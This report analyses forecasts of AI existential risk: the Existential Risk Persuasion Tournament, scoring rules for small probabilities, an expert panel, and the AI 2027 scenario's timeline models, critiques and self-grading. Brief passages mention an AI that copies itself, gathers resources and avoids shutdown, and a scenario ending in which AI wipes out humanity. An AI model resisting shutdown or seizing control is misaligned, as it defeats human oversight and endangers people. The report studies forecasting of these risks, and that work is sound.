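Before Field's survey, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a longer exercise that, unlike the survey, asked for probabilities. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the dangers facing humanity and argued about them online. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy, so the organisers called the exercise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If estimates of these dangers rest on evidence, they should converge after months of paid argument between well-informed people.

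### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why ordinary forecasting contests work poorly for this subject. The stakes are extreme, forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and nobody has good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcomes. Ezra Karger is an economist and the institute's research director, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock led the research that first identified superforecasters.

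Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers finally merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and that the merged groups debated again before everyone submitted new individual forecasts. The paper puts the number of questions at 59 and the institute puts it at 172, presumably because many questions asked about several dates.

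The institute can eventually pay people for accuracy on questions about 2024 or 2030, but not on questions about 2100. For the 2100 questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. For example, a participant might put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% but expect the superforecasters to settle on 1%. She would report both numbers and score well if the superforecasters' median was close to 1%. The hope is that someone who understands a subject will also know what other careful people conclude about it.

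Researchers have tested this method on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that its success carries over to AI risk. They argue that hard work won't help where there is little evidence to find, and that future participants can start from the medians the institute has already published.

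Reciprocal scoring also can't expose an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasters overstate a risk, the winner is whoever best predicts the overstatement. But reciprocal scoring can catch people who wrongly assume that others agree with them, which mattered in this tournament.

### What the participants predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and its full report gives those for AI.

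| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagree more about rarer events. The experts' median is about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe, six times for extinction and eight times for extinction caused by AI.

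Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on various extinction questions were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. Under the logarithmic score, a single forecast of zero for an event that then happened would outweigh any number of good forecasts, yet some people with strong records on everyday questions gave zeros.

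Readers of the announcement noticed that the institute's confidence intervals for the medians looked very narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower limits. Those intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates a group's median, not how close the median is to the truth.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. An expert on AI has no special knowledge of nuclear weapons, so this pattern suggests that something more general than evidence about each danger shaped the estimates. It could be a belief that civilisation is fragile, which Karger thinks plausible. It could also be a wish to see the whole field taken seriously, or just a reluctance to write down very small percentages. The correlation fits all three explanations.

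According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that experts who spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, including that AI might kill everyone. Only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, far fewer than among the experts. The 3% is therefore the median only for the experts who took part.

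The superforecasters ranked nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the opposite order from Ord. One reader calculated that they considered extinction from nuclear war (0.074%) about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered germ (0.01%). Ord had rated engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His table also includes collapses that fall short of extinction, but it is hard to see why that alone would reverse the order.

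### Why few people changed their minds

The institute found that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. On engineered pandemics, the groups' medians even moved apart.

Some participants blamed the format. They exchanged written comments with a dozen people, most of them anonymous, and one recalled waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. A single pandemic question had taken him about 90 minutes. Another thought that dividing people into experts and superforecasters had encouraged stubborn loyalty to the team. A third had wanted to set up calls to find out why people disagreed.

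Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offered an explanation much closer to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. They wrote that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions whose answers would never embarrass them. In support, they noted that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

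The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The superforecasters didn't change their estimates either, so searching for confirming evidence could have kept both the low and the high estimates from changing.

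The finding about how participants predicted other people's forecasts is better evidence of bias, because the institute could check those predictions against the actual forecasts. It shows that the most worried participants misjudged their colleagues' views, but not whether they also misjudged the danger.

Participants who predicted others' views most accurately gave lower estimates of every risk. This could mean that better judges see less danger, but it could also be an artefact of the majority's views. Suppose that 90 people put a risk at 1%, ten people put it at 20%, and everyone assumes the group's median matches their own estimate. The 90 predict the median perfectly and the ten are wrong by a factor of 20, although neither group knows more about the danger than the other.

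### Percentages against odds

The institute also asked members of the public for their estimates and found that changing the wording of the question shifted their answers by far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

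| Median estimate for 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000 and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000. People often confuse the estimates for AI with those for any cause. titotal quotes the institute's figures correctly but then says the estimate for any cause dropped from 5% to 1 in 30 million. The second number is the estimate for AI, and using it doubles the apparent effect. Karger himself, speaking from memory in an interview, gave 6% and 1% as the tournament's estimates for AI, but they were its medians for any cause.

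titotal explains the drop by anchoring. People usually meet percentages between 1 and 99, and usually meet "1 in X" odds when someone is talking about lotteries or lightning, so each format suggests an answer before they have thought about the question. But the institute changed two things at once, the format and the examples, and its results can't separate their effects. A commenter proposed a cleaner experiment in which some people would see "1 in X" examples of common events, such as a die landing on five, while others would see rare events written as percentages.

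The lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction from every cause combined is 1,500 times lower than Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, though his covers a slightly longer period and includes permanent collapse. At least one of the public's two answers must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The higher estimates may be too high because people tend to overestimate rare events. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, this is partly due to an "end-of-scale effect", in which a true probability close to zero leaves much more room to err above it than below it.

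Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on the tournament's participants. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of 600, it would be 1 in 20,000. In the same interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger admitted that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

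This result makes motivated reasoning harder to detect. The graduates had no obvious stake in either answer, yet the way the question was asked changed their estimates by more than motivation is ever likely to. A critic should therefore check how a question was asked before accusing someone of inflating a risk.

### A longer argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion, including video calls. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

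During the debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate itself caused little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of the chatbot model GPT-4. The gap between the groups is much larger than in the tournament because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and because these figures include a collapse lasting a million years as well as extinction.

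The institute used the project to test several explanations of the disagreement. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it. They also expected similar progress in AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking.

The two groups disagreed mainly about how soon things would go wrong. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics described even a 1% risk as high, so the gap between the groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% does not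 necessarily mean that the sceptics thought AI was harmless.

Each side also proposed "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

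Honest forecasters should expect a small figure, even though it sounds like stubbornness. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 1% chance and would multiply her estimate of the risk tenfold if it happened, her estimate will rise sharply in one case in a hundred and drop slightly in the other 99, so on average she should expect it to stay the same. For both sides to expect a question to settle the matter, they would have to disagree about its answer, and the institute found few such disagreements about the years before 2030.

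The institute, citing Kunda, mentioned motivated cognition as one possible reason the groups did not converge. It also found that a change of mind among a participant's peers would be among the most informative events for both groups. This might reflect conformity or a sensible response to learning that trusted peers have seen something new. The institute thought the second explanation more likely but had no way to tell which was right.

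### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's forecasts with outcomes on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the mathematics olympiad, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

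| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the results together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But a single surprise about the pace of AI could explain all four results, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that.

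AI experts expected too little progress, which is the opposite of the error they should have made if they had been overstating what AI could do to make it look dangerous. Their estimates of extinction risk could still be exaggerated, because a person can be sober about test scores and alarmist about what follows from them.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both questions, as one would expect if they wanted the technology to succeed, but two questions are far too few to show that they consistently err in that direction.

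Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if people trusted any of these estimates, they should trust the superforecasters' over the experts'. The similar accuracy of the two groups removes much of the reason for that preference.

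Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would score just as well on extinction in every year before it happened.

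The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With 169 people, a strong relationship would almost certainly have shown up, but the analysis could have missed a weak one because 38 related questions measure skill imprecisely. A commenter on the 2023 announcement had named several forecasters with strong recent records who put the risk from AI higher than most superforecasters did. He admitted that he had only a few cases and had noticed them partly because he agreed with the forecasters.

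More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### The expert panel

The institute now also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in a three-year project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the project. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can see whether they correct themselves.

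So far the experts' forecasts still seem too slow. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament erred in the same direction, and the newer ones were made after several years in which AI had repeatedly beaten expectations.

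In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on this question, though the tournament defined AGI differently.

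*A major flaw* (2025) argued that even the slowest of the panel's three scenarios for 2030 described something close to AGI, so respondents had no way to say that they expected less. The question also asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. For example, someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of panellists to call it rapid, and would then answer 25% for the rapid scenario even though she thought it impossible. The institute revised its report after titotal explained this error.

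In February 2026, the institute published another summary, this one about when superforecasters expected AI to beat humans at forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for their views and that the full report was more cautious. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the dispute, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report.

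### Whether scores can expose an inflated 1%

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scoring people's forecasts of other rare events wouldn't reveal who exaggerates. If someone systematically overestimates rare risks, they concluded, "it is simply empirically undetectable." They imagined a forecaster, F, who always states the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculated that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

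Their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from who happened to get the harder questions. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring, MacKay (2025) warns that scores earned on different sets of events cannot be compared fairly. A tournament avoids this problem by giving everyone the same questions.

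On shared questions, F and G give identical answers whenever the true probability is above 1%, so those questions cancel out. The arithmetic for the remaining questions is this report's own. Let p be the true probability of an event, which F states, while G says 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.01 − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(0.01/p). On average, F therefore gains

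(0.01 − p) − p × ln(0.01/p)

per question. When p is 0.001, this is 0.009 − 0.0023, or about 0.0067. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the gain averages 0.01/4 = 0.0025. After 1,000 such questions, F should lead by about 2.5, which means that what happened was e^2.5, or about 12, times as probable on F's forecasts as on G's. That is fairly strong evidence. F would be ahead in about 92% of such contests, and reaches 95% at about 1,400 questions. The Brier score needs about 1,000.

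| How a critic compares F and G | Questions for a 95% chance that F leads (logarithmic score) |
|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 2 billion each |
| The same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 140,000 |
| Different questions, all below 1% | about 100,000 each |
| The same questions, all below 1% | about 1,400 |

The figure in the top row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they gave only an order of magnitude and left out some constants. Their claim is therefore correct, and even understated, for the comparison they described, but a sensible critic would make a different comparison.

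The size of the lead matters as well as who has it. After only ten questions below 1%, F is also ahead about 95% of the time, because none of the events has happened yet and the lower forecast therefore scores better. Such a lead is tiny and is almost no evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster who understated every risk would also be ahead until one of the events happened.

A critic doesn't even need a rival forecaster. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none occurs, the chance of that result on her own forecasts is

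0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If the true risks were 0.1%, the chance of no events in 300 forecasts would be 74%, about 15 times as high as if they were 1%. A busy forecaster could make 300 forecasts about events such as coups, dam failures or airline crashes. The forecasts need to be independent, though, and 300 questions about whether various countries will fight a nuclear war this year are closer to a single question.

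Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that no scoring rule adequately penalises this kind of error, but the penalty depends on the rule. A forecaster who gives a practically impossible event a 1% chance loses only 0.0001 on the Brier score each time, but 0.01 on the logarithmic score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. MacKay describes another rule, designed for events such as earthquakes, in which a forecaster gives up a fraction of her normal pay equal to the probability she states. If she says one in ten when the true probability is one in a million, she loses a tenth of her pay each day the event doesn't happen. For small probabilities, this rule is almost the same as the logarithmic score.

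The task gets harder as the disputed probabilities get smaller. A critic would need about 790 comparable events, none of which happened, as evidence against forecasts of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for AI. For forecasts of 1 in 10,000, the critic would need about 30,000.

There is no set of comparable events on which to test forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts elections very well and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Her election record is no reason to expect aliens. Similarly, a thousand well-calibrated forecasts of coups and dam failures would show that a forecaster doesn't habitually inflate small probabilities, but her estimate of the risk of extinction from AI could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

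## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

The tournament asked about AI one result at a time, so its participants never had to say how one development would lead to the next. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, laid out a whole sequence of developments, with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more fun to read.

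In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

The authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and hoped readers would argue with them and write rival scenarios. They also came to want American AI development slowed, and published proposals for doing so in August 2026. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Early dates make the case for a slowdown more urgent, so the authors have an obvious motive to forecast them.

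The title suggested more confidence in 2027 than the authors had. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication that median had slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The authors still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and each later year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. Many readers missed this distinction. In January 2026 the authors published a correction, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, to explain that they had never been confident about 2027.

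### How the model produced a date

The authors published a model to support their dates. One method started from METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They assumed that the horizon would keep doubling, chose a horizon long enough to count as superhuman programming, and calculated when AI would reach it. They repeated the calculation many times with different inputs to get a range of dates. A second method estimated when AI would master a test of research engineering, then added time for each remaining gap between the test and real work.

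The first method depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. Suppose that in March 2025 an AI can do 15-minute tasks, that the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and that AI must reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year. These are round figures of roughly the size the authors used. Getting from 15 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings. If each doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, n doublings take

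4.5 × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s months.

| Assumption about the doublings | When AI reaches year-long tasks |
|---|---|
| Each takes 4.5 months | January 2030 |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | December 2027 |
| Each takes 15% less time than the last | May 2027 |

A reasonable person could hold any of these assumptions. The authors argued that extending task length should get easier as tasks grow longer, because someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one. A steady curve and a slightly accelerating one look much alike over the few doublings that METR had observed, but choosing between the first two rows moves the date by two years.

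On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 wherever it started. If AI in March 2025 could do only 15-second tasks, a sixtieth of the assumed length, it would reach year-long tasks just five months later than in the table. With steady doublings, the delay would be more than two years. A forecaster who chooses the accelerating curve has therefore largely determined the forecast date before considering how capable AI is.

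### titotal's critique and the replies

The blogger titotal (2025) mainly criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, but the model is only about 300 lines of code, so he could check how it worked. He thought the arguments for acceleration were weak and the curve fitted past data poorly. Even the option labeled exponential wasn't a plain exponential, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up its own development. He also objected to projections that left out important variables and to graphs that the data didn't justify. One reader of the critique was struck that some of the most important parameters had no error bars.

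Another forecaster had run the authors' code and set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. In *The practical value of flawed models*, that forecaster admitted missing how odd the curve was, along with several other problems titotal found. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He also wished titotal had left the word "bad" out of the title.

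The authors took the criticism well. Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it was published. He had already released an updated model that addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most of them still stood. The authors argued that their flawed model was worth publishing because it was the least bad one available and because critics can't examine unpublished reasoning. titotal would presumably reply that readers don't treat it as a rough draft. He most opposed "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them".

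Lifland didn't fully trust the model either. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. If he had wanted support for an early date, he could have used the model's.

The authors replaced the model in December 2025. By August 2026 they described forecasts based on time horizons as having "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what horizon would amount to full automation and people disagreed sharply about whether the doublings would speed up. In saying so, they conceded much of what titotal had argued. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

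A simple version of the uplift method uses three estimates from Kokotajlo: uplift was 2 in August 2026, the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and full automation of programming corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation arrives in May 2028. If present uplift is only 1.2, the upper end of what a METR study found, the date becomes May 2029. In the old method, the choice of curve shifted the date by more than that.

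The inputs are still uncertain. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of the company's programming tool and the second was a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. The authors acknowledged that employees probably overestimate their own uplift, but argued that this wouldn't affect the trend unless the bias was growing.

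All three methods gave similar dates, but this is a weak reason for more confidence because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. Kokotajlo did take it as a reason for more confidence. The authors disclosed in a footnote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his own inputs.

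### The authors grade their predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measure they estimated a pace, where 100% means that AI progressed as fast as in the scenario. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Prediction | In the scenario | Outcome |
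|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario's starting score on SWE-bench was 72%, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue slightly beat the forecast.

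Other results depended on which version of the forecast the graders used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. It was growing at only 66% of the pace shown in the graph they had originally given readers, which contained an error. The authors reported both numbers. The 66% figure is a fairer grade of what they told the public, though the 104% figure is more useful for judging the model.

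The forecasters also had to decide how to combine the measures. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. But the forecasters thought computing power mattered less than what AI could do, so they averaged by category instead, which gave 58% to 66% and made their scenario look worse. This is good evidence that they weren't just trying to look right, though they chose the method after seeing the outcomes, and a less scrupulous grader could have used the same freedom to report 84%.

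The authors graded the rest of the story qualitatively and judged most of it to be on pace. Some of those predictions were too easy to count for much. The authors acknowledged this about a passage on how companies train AI to follow written rules, which was already true when they published. Other predictions were too vague. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently", and one reader who took this to mean daily or weekly gave the prediction a B or B minus.

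By July 2026 the authors thought the pace was nearer 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. AI progress may well have sped up, but the authors had also dropped old predictions from the grading, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had been among their worst misses. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for tracking the current pace, but it makes the 65% and 75% figures hard to compare.

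The biggest miss in August was public salience, or how much the public thinks about AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a different one, because AI did seem more salient to them. They may be right, but Kunda's account predicts this kind of second look at an unwelcome result. They made no such excuse for the section set in mid-2026, in which China consolidates its AI projects and prioritizes computing power, and called it "more of a miss".

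The authors use the pace of progress to adjust their dates. In the story, AI automates programming about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, automation would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and arrive in December 2027. At 75% it would arrive in August 2027, and at 90% in March. The calculation assumes a constant pace, which the authors doubted in February because they expected spending on computing power to grow more slowly.

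### Outside graders

No independent reviewer seems to have graded all of AI 2027's predictions. The newsletter Second Thoughts drew conclusions from the authors' own grades, and the authors objected that it had misread some of them. For example, it treated 80% as the score for revenue, but that figure was an average of the scores for revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, and company value, which was behind. An outsider who relies on the authors' grades can find mistakes in their reasoning but can't tell whether the grades are correct.

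Ramez Naam made a more independent comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work, which is messier than the tasks METR tests. He found that between June and October, the length of real research task that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 implied. By that measure, the authors' grade is too generous. But the comparison covers only one measure over a few months, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had released nothing as detailed.

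Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a wider group of forecasters over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but Todd wrote that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. So the people with the largest financial interest in fast progress were more accurate than many forecasters with no such interest. Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might soon match people, so he too was grading a debate in which he had taken a side.

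Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, independently evaluated Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Nardo concluded that its technical forecasts had held up, but that most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture had not. The failed prediction about China suggests that AI 2027 may follow the same pattern.

### Later, then earlier

The authors' dates moved later during 2025, as did the median forecast for general AI on the public forecasting site Metaculus. This parallel shift suggests that the authors were responding to evidence that other people saw too.

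AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In November the authors switched to a more demanding milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would rely on it alone even if it could have the world's best human researchers instead.

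| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

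The August dates aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones, because until then the authors had not agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down. From August on, they all forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, which tends to give earlier dates.

The November revision followed a report from METR, four of whose researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In both earlier gradings, it had been well behind. Part of that reversal may be real, but this measure has always rested on estimates, and the authors had already revised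 the one for its starting point after publication.

Outsiders can't check the new estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. The article also reported that critics questioned how far METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

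### Honest and motivated revisions

An honest forecaster should expect her estimate to stay the same on average. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that something other than new evidence is influencing her, such as reluctance to admit how wrong she was.

A forecast date can move later without any bias. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, her median date is always 6.6 years away. Each year without the event moves that date a year later, although she has learned nothing about the annual risk. This effect explains little of the AI 2027 authors' shift to later dates in 2025, because they had given AI hardly any chance of automating programming that early.

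Kokotajlo's median moved later between the first draft and publication, later again during 2025, and then earlier three times in 2026. It changed direction once in five revisions. Five tosses of a fair coin produce at most one change 31% of the time, so the pattern fits honest updating but can't confirm it. The revisions do count against his having defended a fixed date. But a motivated forecaster could also move in both directions, postponing a prediction that is about to fail and bringing it forward when politicians start to listen. The November update, published while American politicians were debating AI rules, called for an industry-wide pause.

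In April, a reply in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed the kinds of evidence that would change the forecast, including a solid trend in uplift. The METR report, which prompted the largest revision, was close to that. This also makes the revisions look more honest, because saying in advance what would count makes it harder to seize on whatever evidence is convenient.

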